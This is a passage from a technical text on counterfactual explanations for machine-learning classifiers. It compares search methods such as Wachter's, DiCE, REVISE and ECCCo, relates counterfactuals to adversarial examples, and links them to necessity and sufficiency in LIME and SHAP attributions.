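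Wachter and colleagues saw this effect when they searched for changes that would give law students an average predicted grade. They tried three cost functions, and the table shows the resulting grade-point averages (GPA) and entrance-exam scores for two students whose race the search left unchanged.

| Cost function | Student with GPA 3.1, exam 39.0 | Student with GPA 2.7, exam 18.3 |
|---|---|---|
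| Squared Euclidean, raw units | GPA 1.5, exam 38.4 | GPA 8.4, exam 20.6 |
| Squared Euclidean, adjusted for each feature's spread | GPA 3.0, exam 34.0 | GPA 2.9, exam 34.1 |
| Absolute changes divided by MAD | GPA 3.1, exam 34.0 | GPA 2.7, exam 34.9 |

In raw units, a one-point change in GPA counts as much as a one-point change in the exam score, although exam scores vary far more. The first search therefore mostly changes GPA, even to an impossible 8.4, while the last search changes only the exam score.

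### Stopping on the wrong side of the boundary

The lender example also shows why step 3 is necessary. If the search aims for a score of exactly 0.5, we can calculate the score it settles on for each value of λ:

| λ | Squared Euclidean cost | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.516 | 0.550 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 0.511 |
| 1,000 | 0.5002 | 0.501 |

The model still accepts all these inputs. The distance term always favours keeping x′ close to the original, so the score approaches the target without reaching it. Setting the target slightly past the boundary solves this. With a target of 0.49, the squared Euclidean search reaches 0.493 at λ = 100, and the model rejects the input. Wachter and colleagues may have met the same effect with a network that predicts diabetes risk. With a target of 0.5, the counterfactuals for all three women in their example scored 0.51. If these women started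 above 0.5, the search stopped just short of the target.

Pal and colleagues note that methods of this type turn the validity requirement into a penalty. The methods' stopping rules therefore guarantee neither that the counterfactual is valid nor that it is the nearest one.

### Several counterfactuals at once

A single counterfactual may ask for something the applicant cannot do. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together and rewards them for differing from one another. It minimises

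(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

The first two terms are Wachter and colleagues' terms averaged over the set, except that the weight now multiplies the distance from the original input. In the third, K is a table with one row and one column per counterfactual, and det is its determinant. The entry for cᵢ and cⱼ is 1/(1 + distance between them). For two counterfactuals at distance D, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at D = 1 and 0.94 at D = 3. The term therefore penalizes duplicates strongly but changes little when distinct counterfactuals move further apart.

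DiCE also replaces the squared loss. With a target probability of 1, a squared loss would keep favoring further changes to an applicant's values long after the model's decision had changed. DiCE's loss falls to zero once the probability of the desired class reaches about 73%. This leaves a safety margin above the usual threshold of 50% but requires a somewhat larger change to the applicant's values.

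The search starts from random points and runs for at most 5,000 steps. It treats each category, such as "renter", as a number between 0 and 1, and picks the category with the highest number at the end. This rounding changes the counterfactual, so a validity check is reliable only if it comes afterwards. A final step resets continuous features that changed only slightly to their original values, for as long as the predicted class stays the same.

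Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 inputs from each of four datasets, and nearly all its counterfactuals were valid. Restarting a single-counterfactual search from random points did much worse on COMPAS, which has only one continuous feature. When they asked that search for ten counterfactuals, most were duplicates or invalid. However, DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original input, because diversity and closeness conflict.

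### What one query can confirm

A valid counterfactual guarantees that the model gives the stated output for the stated input, but it guarantees nothing about other inputs. Because the output is guaranteed for that input, Mothilal and colleagues describe counterfactuals as always truthful about the model, unlike surrogates, which only approximate it.

Finding a counterfactual doesn't establish that it is the only one. In the lender example, the model also refuses if x₂ alone falls by slightly more than 0.5, and infinitely many combinations in between also lead to refusal. Freiesleben (2020) points out in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that even the nearest counterfactual need not be unique.

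A counterfactual also gives no information about the points between the original input and the new one, or around the new one. Showing that an income of £45,000 would have been enough does not show that £46,000 would be too, though an applicant will naturally assume so. The assumption holds if the model's score never falls as income rises, but the counterfactual provides no evidence of that. Gradient-based searches can also give very different counterfactuals for nearly identical inputs. In the experiments of *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023), DiCE was in most cases less robust to changes in the input than the paper's own method.

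Showing that no closer counterfactual exists means ruling out every closer input. Artelt and colleagues surveyed proven results on this problem. It is computationally hard for ensembles and most single models, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Decision trees are exceptions, as are models where, for each feature, the output only rises or only falls as that feature increases. Under some assumptions, it is hard even to find a counterfactual within a fixed factor of the smallest possible distance.

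Exact methods exist nonetheless. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) translates the model into logical formulas and uses a solver to check whether any counterfactual lies within a given distance. If one does, the method repeats the check with a smaller distance; if not, it tries a larger one. If distances run from 0 to 1, ten checks locate the smallest distance that contains a counterfactual to within about 0.001, and the user gets both a counterfactual and a proven lower bound on that distance. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) uses mixed-integer programming to obtain similar guarantees for neural networks. According to Pal and colleagues, such experiments covered networks with at most about 18,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

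Pal and colleagues' method, DASH, gives up the guarantee but checks that a counterfactual is valid before returning it. They compared it with nine earlier heuristic methods in 9,000 cases. In 94.6% of cases, DASH found a valid counterfactual within 5% of the best distance that any of the heuristics achieved. The next best method did so in 41.1%. Each of the older methods therefore usually returned either an invalid result or one noticeably further away than necessary. An exact solver could certify the nearest counterfactual within its time limit in 3,448 cases, and DASH came within 1% of that distance in 82.7% of them.

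### Selection by the optimiser

Finding the nearest counterfactual creates a different problem, because the search returns the single closest point and a small flaw in the model can change which point that is. Suppose training left the lender's model with a flaw that makes it also refuse everyone inside a circle of radius 0.005 around (1, 0.95). The nearest refusal is now only 0.045 away, and the explanation switches from a change mainly in x₁ to a decrease in x₂ alone.

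The circle contains about 0.2% of the inputs within the old distance of 0.108, so an attribution weight that averages over this neighbourhood would hardly change. The counterfactual is valid and is the nearest one, but it depends entirely on the flaw. An applicant who lowered x₂ by 0.06 instead of 0.05 would overshoot the circle, and the model would accept them again.

With many features, smaller flaws in the boundary can also determine the explanation. If the distance to the boundary in each of 100 directions is independently and normally distributed around 1 unit, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the nearest crossing will be about 0.75 units away on average. The explanation will consist of the features for which the boundary happened to bulge inwards. Retraining the model on slightly different data could move the bulges and change the explanation.

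This resembles the selection bias in attribution, where fresh samples correct an inflated weight. But repeating the query for a counterfactual only confirms it, because the irregularity is part of f. The problem is what people infer from the counterfactual about the rest of the model.

Better optimisation can produce a counterfactual that is closer to the applicant but less representative of how the model treats similar applicants. At the applicant's position, the gradient points mainly along x₁ and contains no information about the isolated circle, so a gradient search will probably miss the circle, while an exact search is certain to find it.

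### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. A typical one is a photograph with changes too faint for people to notice. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that such an input is essentially "a counterfactual by a different name".

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how close the two are for a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, where w lists the coefficients and the boundary is at 0. Write m for the gap between the target score and the current one, and put λ on the cost, as they do. With squared Euclidean cost, the method of Wachter and colleagues and two well-known attacks change the input by these amounts:

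| Method | Change to the input |
|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | m·w / (‖w‖² + λ) |
| DeepFool | −f(x)·w / ‖w‖² |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | c·w, where c is a setting of the attack |

All three move in the direction of w and differ only in how far they go. If the target is the boundary itself, m equals −f(x), and the first two become identical as λ approaches zero. The third matches them when c = m/‖w‖². In the lender example, the Euclidean answer of −0.106 and −0.024 is exactly the step that DeepFool would take. (Pawelczyk and colleagues give a specific nonzero λ for exact equality, but it results from a factor of 1/λ that goes missing in their appendix.)

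They also prove upper bounds on the distance between the solutions, which shrink as the input gets closer to the boundary. No pair of solutions violated the bounds on three real datasets. To compare the methods further, they ranked features by how much each method changed them and computed the correlation between the rankings. These are the averages for a neural network trained on COMPAS:

| | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool | NAE |
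|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| C-CHVAE | 0.67 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

C-CHVAE, which produces counterfactuals, and NAE, which produces attacks, both search the internal space of a generative model trained to imitate the data. Their objectives are identical if they use the same generative model and every feature is allowed to change.

The agreement depends partly on using the same distance measure, which was Euclidean in all the experiments. Wachter and colleagues recommend measuring distance by absolute changes. With that measure, the counterfactual for the lender's model changes only x₁, while DeepFool still changes both features.

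Freiesleben argues that two properties nevertheless separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples. First, an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A perfect digit classifier would still have counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn until it really is a 9, but it would have no adversarial examples. Second, an adversarial example only has to be close enough to the original input, whereas a counterfactual must be as close as possible. Otherwise it might include an unnecessary change, for example to an applicant's gender, and the applicant would wrongly conclude that gender had affected the decision.

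Much of what existing searches return would not count as a counterfactual under the second criterion. The first criterion requires a correct answer to compare with, and Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have none. It is hard to apply to loan decisions because nobody can observe whether an applicant who exists only as a changed input would have repaid.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in what their features mean to people. "Your income was too low" is an explanation because people understand income, whereas the redness of one pixel means nothing to them. Browne and Swift reject two other accounts of the difference, both offered by Wachter and colleagues. The first is that attacks make tiny changes to many features, but changing a single pixel is often enough to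 fool an image classifier. The second is that adversarial images could not occur in the real world, but some still work after being printed and photographed.

Changing meaningful features can still produce an adversarial example. In one of Freiesleben's cases, an applicant gets a loan by adding two imaginary pets to the application form. The number of pets is a meaningful feature, but the change still exploits a weakness in the model.

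Freiesleben also explains why searches on images so often find misclassified inputs. Images have thousands of features, and training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, with different classes far apart. The optimiser looks for the closest input with a different predicted class, which is likely to be unlike anything in the training data, where the model is unreliable. This explanation is an argument rather than a measurement.

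Whether the model misclassifies the changed input does not affect the explanation's faithfulness. The statement "with two more pets, the model would have accepted" is as true of f as one about income. An auditor would want to know it, but an applicant looking for advice should probably not receive it.

### Properties that no explainer can combine

Validity covers only one point, so we might want an explainer with stronger guarantees. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, AAMAS 2026) states nine desirable properties, or axioms, and proves that seven combinations of them are impossible to satisfy. The results cover features with finitely many values, so a feature such as income has to be divided into bands.

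Three of the axioms make one of these combinations:

- Success. The explainer returns at least one explanation for every input.
- Novelty. An explanation contains only feature values that the input does not already have.
- Strong validity. No input with these values gets the original class, whatever its other features are.

Suppose a model accepts applicants who have exactly one of two features, A and B, and refuses everyone else. An applicant with neither feature would be accepted after adding A, but having A does not guarantee acceptance, because the model refuses anyone who has both. The same is true of B, and adding both leads to another refusal. No set of new values satisfies strong validity, which requires that the values guarantee acceptance whatever the applicant's other features are. An explainer must therefore either return nothing or settle for weak validity, which requires only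 that the change works for this applicant.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that the axioms lead to five types of counterfactual. They illustrate these types with a classifier that suggests an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. If the weather is freezing and the friend likes reading, it suggests the cinema.

| Type | What it guarantees | Always exists? | Example for this input |
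|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | No input without these values gets this class | No | None |
| Local necessary reason | Replacing all these values in this input, with any others, changes its class | No | None |
| Global sufficient reason | No input with these values gets this class | Yes | Hot |
| Local sufficient reason, sceptical | The same, using only values new to this input | No | Hot |
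| Local sufficient reason, credulous | Putting these new values into this input changes its class | Yes | Skiing |

"Sufficient" here means sufficient to avoid the original class. Hot weather always leads to the beach, so "hot" is sufficient to avoid the cinema. If the friend likes skiing instead of reading, the suggestion changes to the mountains, but in mild weather a friend who likes skiing still gets the cinema.

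Nearly all existing explainers belong to the last type, including every method that picks the valid change with the smallest distance, so their guarantees are among the weakest. A gradient search may not meet even this guarantee, since it can stop before it finds a valid counterfactual.

The stronger guarantees are also much harder to verify. Amgoud and Cooper show that, for models that can be expressed as a logical formula over on/off features, checking a credulous reason takes time proportional to the number of features. It is computationally hard to check that a change is the nearest one, or that certain values rule out the original class for every input.

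## Valid counterfactuals that may still misrepresent the model

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, trained a small neural network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and used three methods to turn a picture of a 9 into a 7. The network gave all three results a very high probability of being a 7. The basic search of Wachter and colleagues returned a picture almost indistinguishable from the 9. A method from Schut and colleagues, which greedily changes pixels until the network is confident, returned what looks like an adversarial example. The third method, REVISE, returned a picture that looks much more like a 7.

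Validity can't rank these pictures, because the network does classify each one as claimed. Local fidelity can't rank them either, because it compares a surrogate's outputs with the model's, and a counterfactual search has no surrogate. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that there are no clear guidelines for using individual measures of counterfactuals beyond checking validity. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of 14 counterfactual methods on 18 datasets, computes validity, closeness, sparsity (how few features change) and plausibility, none of which measures what the network has learned about 7s.

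### Searching only among realistic inputs

REVISE comes from Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on the same kind of data as the classifier. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers z, and the decoder g turns such a list back into an input. The search adjusts z instead of the input and minimises

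loss(f(g(z)), y′) + λ · cost(g(z))

where y′ is again the chosen output. Whatever z the search settles on, the counterfactual is something the decoder produced, so it will look realistic if the autoencoder is good.

The objection is that the result then reflects both the decoder and the model being explained. For example, the lender's model uses only the lower end of an applicant's FICO range, but a decoder trained on real applications has learned that the two ends move together, so REVISE might raise both by 16 points. That counterfactual would be valid and realistic, but the change in the upper end would come entirely from the decoder. The basic search would raise only the lower end. No real application could look like that, but the change would show which feature the model uses.

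A good decoder also hides the network's weaknesses. If it can produce only clean digits, it can't produce the barely altered 9 that the network classifies as a 7, so someone checking the network would not learn of this error.

Several later papers raise the same concern. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns that an external encoder may introduce bias if it isn't aligned with the classifier. According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), it can be hard to tell whether a generated image reflects the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's assumptions about images, or artefacts of the optimisation.

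### Likely samples from what the classifier has learned

Altmeyer and colleagues define a plausible counterfactual as a sample from p(x | y′), the real distribution of inputs in the target class, and a faithful one as a sample from p_θ(x | y′), the distribution that the classifier, with parameters θ, has learned for that class. If the target class is the digit 7, a faithful counterfactual matches what the classifier has learned a 7 to be, even if it looks like noise to people.

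An ordinary classifier doesn't output such a distribution, but we can read one into its logits, the raw class scores behind its probabilities. Altmeyer and colleagues treat the negative logit of the target class as an energy, E(x | y′), and assume that inputs with low energy are likely:

p_θ(x | y′) ∝ exp(−E(x | y′))

To draw samples, they start from random inputs and repeatedly move downhill on the energy while adding noise, a procedure called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics:

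xⱼ₊₁ = xⱼ − (ε²/2) · ∇ₓE(xⱼ | y′) + ε · rⱼ

Here ε sets the step size and rⱼ is fresh Gaussian noise. (The preprint's formula omits the gradient symbol ∇ₓ, which must be a slip, since the energy is a single number and can't usefully be subtracted from an input with many features.) The sampler takes 500 steps for each sample and draws ten samples per counterfactual on real-world data.

A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance to these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance to real examples of the target class. Both distances are Euclidean for tabular data and use a measure of structural dissimilarity for images.

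Some details of this measurement matter:

- The noise is very weak. Altmeyer and colleagues follow a common practice of setting the step size and the noise separately, with a coefficient of 1 on the gradient and noise of standard deviation 0.01. With that coefficient, the formula requires noise of about 1.41. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, note that without noise this kind of sampling finds only the peaks of the distribution. The samples are therefore probably closer to inputs with extreme logits than to typical members of the learned class.
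- If the model ignores a feature, the energy has no slope in that direction. The feature stays near its random starting value, drifting by only about 0.2 over 500 steps, so the score partly depends on how the starting points were chosen.
- An average distance can favour places where there are no samples. If the samples lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, a point on the circle has an average distance of 1.27 to them, while the empty centre has an average distance of 1. The implausibility score has the same problem.

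### The ECCCo objective

ECCCo, the method that Altmeyer and colleagues propose, searches for the x′ that minimises

loss(f(x′), y′) + λ₁ · d(x, x′) + λ₂ · E(x′ | y′) + λ₃ · Ω(x′)

- The loss and the distance d play the same roles as in the basic search.
- The energy E pulls the counterfactual towards inputs that the model treats as likely members of the target class. Lowering the energy just means raising the target logit, so the search itself doesn't need any Langevin samples.
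- The last term, Ω, penalises uncertain predictions. It comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to decide which labels the model can't reasonably exclude for an input. Suppose this calibration keeps every label with a probability of at least 20%. A 70/30 prediction then keeps two labels and a 90/10 prediction keeps one. Ω is a smooth version of the number of labels kept, so it pushes the counterfactual away from the decision boundary.

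A variant called ECCCo+ searches along the data's principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. This restricts the search much as REVISE does, but with a simpler tool than an autoencoder.

The energy term can easily push a counterfactual too far past the decision boundary. On California Housing, a dataset of house prices, λ₁ and λ₂ were both 0.1. So if d is the sum of absolute changes, the gain in energy exceeds the added distance penalty wherever the target logit rises by more than 1 per unit of change, and the search continues however far past the boundary it already is. In a linear model the logit rises without limit, so exp(−E) isn't a proper probability distribution unless the inputs are bounded. Altmeyer and colleagues noticed that ECCCo sometimes overshoots unless it is properly regularised.

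### Results on two kinds of model

They tested the methods on eight datasets. For each tabular dataset, they drew 100 inputs with random target classes and repeated this 50 times. These are the average results for valid counterfactuals on California Housing, where lower is better. The plain ensemble combines five ordinary networks. The other ensemble consists of joint-energy models, which are also trained to assign low energy to real data and high energy to samples they generate.

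| Method | Plain: unfaithfulness | Plain: implausibility | Joint-energy: unfaithfulness | Joint-energy: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Schut and colleagues | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

On the plain ensemble, there is a clear trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility. ECCCo has the lowest unfaithfulness and by far the highest implausibility, while REVISE has the lowest implausibility. But ECCCo's advantage in faithfulness is only 9% over the basic search, and its counterfactuals are still far from the samples. They also require large changes, with an average sum of absolute changes of 4.77, compared with 1.05 for the basic search and 5.42 for REVISE.

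On the joint-energy ensemble the trade-off mostly disappears, as we would expect if these models have learned a distribution close to the real one. However, REVISE is then as faithful as ECCCo by this measure, even though it relies on a separate generative model. (REVISE found valid counterfactuals in only 62% of cases for this ensemble and 74% for the plain one, and the table leaves out its failures. ECCCo always succeeded.)

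Altmeyer and colleagues write that ECCCo substantially improves plausibility over the basic search on both tabular datasets in their main results. This is true for the joint-energy ensembles, but ECCCo made plausibility much worse for the plain ones. On Give Me Some Credit, one of the two datasets, implausibility rose from 0.95 to 2.13.

Nearly all of ECCCo's improvement in faithfulness on the plain California Housing ensemble came from the energy term. Dropping that term raised unfaithfulness from 3.69 to 4.03, while dropping the conformal term raised it only to 3.70.

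On MNIST, the methods barely differ in unfaithfulness. For a plain network like the one in the opening example, ECCCo scored 0.243, the basic search and the method of Schut and colleagues both scored 0.247, and REVISE scored 0.248. These differences exceed the variation between runs, but they seem too small to determine which 7 best explains the network. Implausibility for the same network varied more, from 0.301 to 0.420.

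The appendix gives another reason for caution. Altmeyer and colleagues also tested an earlier version of ECCCo that penalised the distance to the samples directly. With that penalty removed, it should run the same search as ECCCo without the energy term. For the plain ensemble, the two match in implausibility, uncertainty, cost, sparsity and validity, but their unfaithfulness scores are 1.24 and 4.05. The most likely explanation is that the scores were computed from samples drawn in different ways. If so, how the samples are drawn affects the unfaithfulness score far more than the choice between any two methods in the table.

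### A score close to the objective

ECCCo lowers the energy of its counterfactual, and the unfaithfulness score measures distance to low-energy samples. ECCCo therefore scores well partly because it optimises a quantity closely related to the score, much as a random search that optimises a deletion test scores well on that test. Its good results can't show that the score measures faithfulness.

An independent check would test whether a "faithful" counterfactual helps people predict the model's output on other inputs. None of the six measures that Altmeyer and colleagues report (unfaithfulness, implausibility, uncertainty, cost, sparsity and validity) is this kind of test.

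### Two models with the same outputs

The more basic problem is that the learned distribution need not affect the model's decisions. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences between logits. But it changes the energy, and therefore the distribution we attribute to the model.

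Suppose a lender's model uses only income x, measured so that the boundary is at 0. The logit for approval is x and the logit for refusal is −x. We can add a function to both:

| Added to both logits | Probability of approval at x = 1 | Most likely income for approval, according to the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% | None, since the logit rises forever |
| −x²/2 | 88% | 1 |
| −(x − 5)²/2 | 88% | 6 |

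The three models all assign the same probability of approval to any given applicant, but a typical faithful counterfactual has an income around 1 for the second model and around 6 for the third. Someone who could query only the probabilities couldn't tell the models apart, so this kind of faithfulness is not a property of f's behaviour. The sampling also needs gradients, as the basic search does, so the score doesn't work for models such as decision trees, as Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge.

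One reply is that training might happen to tie the energy to the data. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) observes that ordinary training does not push a classifier to relate these shared shifts to image features. Srinivas and Fleuret still conjecture that some alignment arises unintentionally, which would explain why the gradients of ordinary networks look structured. When they trained an image network to strengthen the alignment, its gradients became more useful as explanations, but its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%.

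Joint-energy models can more plausibly be said to have learned a distribution, because their training includes fitting one. The definition therefore makes most sense for joint-energy models, the kind on which REVISE matched ECCCo on California Housing. Even in these models, the decision depends only on differences between logits.

### Other definitions of a faithful counterfactual

Some papers use "faithful" differently. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019), which introduced C-CHVAE, calls a counterfactual faithful if it is not an outlier and is connected to regions with plenty of real data. We have been calling this plausibility. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) requires both a realistic change and a strong response from the classifier. It criticises most existing image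 methods for ensuring only realism, which allows spurious changes that are realistic and happen to flip the class.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) requires that a counterfactual be realistic, that realistic inputs close to it get the same class, and that the change run at nearly a right angle to the decision boundary. The second condition would exclude many isolated flaws, such as the tiny circle of refusals in the previous section. The first and third can conflict. For the model that uses only the lower end of the FICO range, a change at a right angle to the boundary raises only that end, which is unrealistic. Raising both ends equally is realistic but runs at 45 degrees to the boundary.

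The paper can't check these conditions directly, so one of its substitutes is to retrain the classifier and count how many counterfactuals also change the new model's prediction. This is a good test of whether a counterfactual depends on a quirk of a particular training run, but a counterfactual that accurately reflects such a quirk in the deployed model still counts as a failure.

Madsen and colleagues' two conditions from the first section give another ranking. All three 7s satisfy agreement, because the network gives the stated output for each. The REVISE picture is the most likely to have training support, since it looks most like the training data. So a definition designed for attributions would favour the picture whose faithfulness Altmeyer and colleagues doubt.

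### An independent test, and training on counterfactuals

*CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared ECCCo with its own method and several others. They generated 100 counterfactuals for each model and method in each of two runs, and scored plausibility by how far each counterfactual was from being an outlier in the target class, so higher is better. For a plain network on California Housing, ECCCo scored −0.61 and the basic search 0.47. On German Credit, the scores were 0.21 and 0.77, and 79% of ECCCo's counterfactuals were valid, against 84% for the basic search.

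This supports the earlier finding that ECCCo's counterfactuals are implausible for plain networks. It doesn't test whether they are faithful, and defenders of ECCCo could reply that an ordinary network hasn't learned a realistic distribution. (Bilkhoo and colleagues' own method scored 0.72 and 1.00, but they report it at the setting that gave it the best plausibility.)

Their criticism of the conformal term is more general. Conformal prediction guarantees how often its set of labels contains the right one, but only for inputs that arise in the same way as the calibration data. Counterfactuals instead come from an optimiser, which may pick a point far from any data, where a confident prediction means little. ECCCo also only penalises uncertainty, so it can return a counterfactual for which more than one label remains possible. Altmeyer and his co-authors later dropped the conformal term because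 faithfulness depended mainly on the energy.

That later work, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, changes the model instead of the search. During training, it generates counterfactuals for the current model and adds this term to the usual loss:

E(x⁺ | y′) − E(x′ | y′)

where x⁺ is a real example of the target class and x′ is a counterfactual. Minimising the term lowers the energy of the real example and raises that of the counterfactual, so the model gradually learns to treat unrealistic counterfactuals as unlikely. The method also uses unfinished counterfactuals, which have changed only slightly, as adversarial examples that the model must still classify correctly.

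The average distance to real examples of the target class fell by a mean of 16% across nine datasets. It fell by about 10% on three of the four real-world tabular datasets and hardly changed on the fourth, a census dataset called Adult. The reduction of "up to 90%" that the paper highlights comes from a different measure on artificial data arranged in concentric circles.

Training with ECCCo's counterfactuals generally worked better than training with those from REVISE. The paper presents this as confirmation that the most faithful explanations are the most useful for training. It is some evidence, but we would expect ECCCo to do well anyway, because the training term uses the same energy that ECCCo minimises and the main results also use ECCCo to generate the evaluation counterfactuals.

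Valid counterfactuals became harder to find on some datasets. On Adult, the share of searches that reached the target class fell from 99% to 68%. The paper attributes this to a smaller set of possible solutions and notes that longer searches can raise the share.

The trained models also kept much more of their accuracy under adversarial attack, usually with little loss on ordinary inputs. This suggests that ordinary networks' strange counterfactuals reflect a real weakness that a search restricted to realistic inputs could easily miss.

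## Where the two kinds of explanation disagree

The German-Credit dataset describes borrowers by 20 features and labels each one a good or bad credit risk. Mothilal and Tan (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, trained a neural network on it and explained 200 predictions with several methods. On average, LIME ranked a borrower's number of existing credits at the bank 13th in importance and their number of dependents 18th. Yet for 98% of the borrowers, DiCE's counterfactuals changed these two features most often.

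A feature can have a small attribution weight and still appear in many counterfactuals, so a disagreement between the two methods doesn't show that either is wrong. To compare them, we need a property of the model that both could reflect.

### Necessity and sufficiency as shares

Mothilal and Tan define two such properties, drawing on a philosophical theory of what makes something the cause of an event. Each is a share of a chosen set of contexts, which are possible feature values.

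- Necessity is the share of contexts in which changing a feature, and nothing else, changes the output.
- Sufficiency is the share of contexts in which keeping the feature's value preserves the output while the other features vary.

The first two rows below use the lender's model from the section on counterfactual search, which accepts an applicant if 0.45·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ is at least 0.5. The applicant's values are (1, 1), and we assume that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. With x₂ left at 1, the model refuses whenever x₁ is below 0.89, so x₁ has a necessity of 0.89. With x₁ left at 1, the model accepts only if x₂ is at least 0.5, so x₁ has a sufficiency of 0.50. The other rows are scores that Mothilal and Tan report.

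| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Sufficiency | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, training data as baseline | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| SHAP, median as baseline | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Share of DiCE's counterfactuals that change the feature | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| The same share for the search of Wachter and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.975 |

Some researchers argue that counterfactuals focus on necessity, while LIME and SHAP focus on sufficiency. A counterfactual changes a few features, leaves the rest alone and gets a different output, which suggests that the original values were necessary for the original output. For a yes-or-no output, LIME's coefficient for a feature estimates the sufficiency of the feature's original value minus the sufficiency of the value that replaces it. SHAP measures how often including the feature leads to the observed output.

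### Why the link depends on sampling

LIME's weights fit this argument fairly well here. The weight for x₁ is 4.9 times the weight for x₂. The two features' sufficiencies differ by a similar factor, 4.5, while their necessities differ by a factor of only 1.8.

SHAP's scores don't fit, because in this example they reflect necessity as much as sufficiency. When SHAP explains the decisions of a two-feature model, each Shapley value is the average of two numbers: the feature's necessity, and its sufficiency minus the share of all inputs that the model accepts (0.03 here). This gives 0.68 for x₁ and 0.29 for x₂, almost exactly the scores in the table. With 20 features, necessity and sufficiency each make up a twentieth of the average, and the other 90% comes from combinations that keep some of the other features and replace the rest.

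LIME's link to sufficiency also depends on p, the probability that a perturbation keeps each feature. When p is close to 1, the other features almost always keep their original values, so keeping this feature almost always preserves the output. The sufficiency of the replacement value is then the share of cases in which the output stays the same when only this feature changes, or 1 minus the necessity. LIME's weight is the difference between the two sufficiencies, so it equals the necessity. This is why the earlier weights for "A AND B" and "A OR B" were 1 and 0 when p was near 1, but 0 and 1 when p was near 0. Depending on its kernel, LIME can measure necessity, sufficiency or a mixture of the two.

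The SHAP scores with the median baseline result from a coincidence. The median of x₂ is about 0.5, and an applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5 scores exactly 0.5, just enough for acceptance. Replacing x₂ with its median therefore doesn't change the decision, and x₂ gets a SHAP score of zero. If the median were 0.49, both features would get SHAP scores of 0.5.

A valid counterfactual also doesn't show that the value it changes was fully necessary for the prediction. In an example from Amgoud and Cooper, a classifier suggests the cinema for a friend who likes reading when the weather is freezing. Changing "reading" to "skiing" changes the suggestion, but changing it to "climbing" does not, so "reading" has a necessity of only 50%. The change to "skiing" is still a valid counterfactual, because a counterfactual needs only one alternative value that changes the suggestion.

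The last two rows of the table show another problem. Mothilal and Tan turn counterfactuals into an attribution by counting how often each feature changes, so a tiny change counts as much as a large one. The counterfactual with the smallest sum of absolute changes does not change x₂, yet both searches changed it in about 97% of their results. The most likely reason is that the searches start from random points and stop before x₂ returns to exactly 1.

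### The tests on credit and income data

For their main experiment, Mothilal and Tan used German-Credit and two datasets with eight features each, Adult-Income and LendingClub. They ranked features with LIME and SHAP for 200 test inputs from each dataset, then ran DiCE and the search method of Wachter and colleagues under two restrictions.

Necessity was measured by how many of the requested counterfactuals the search found when it could change only a single feature, chosen from the three highest-ranked. Sufficiency was measured by how far the success rate fell, compared with an unrestricted search, when that feature was fixed and the search could change all the others. Between one and eight different counterfactuals were requested for each input.

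On German-Credit, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three nearly always reversed the prediction. The pattern on Adult-Income was similar but weaker. Sufficiency was close to zero on both datasets because counterfactual searches succeeded almost every time, even with a top feature fixed.

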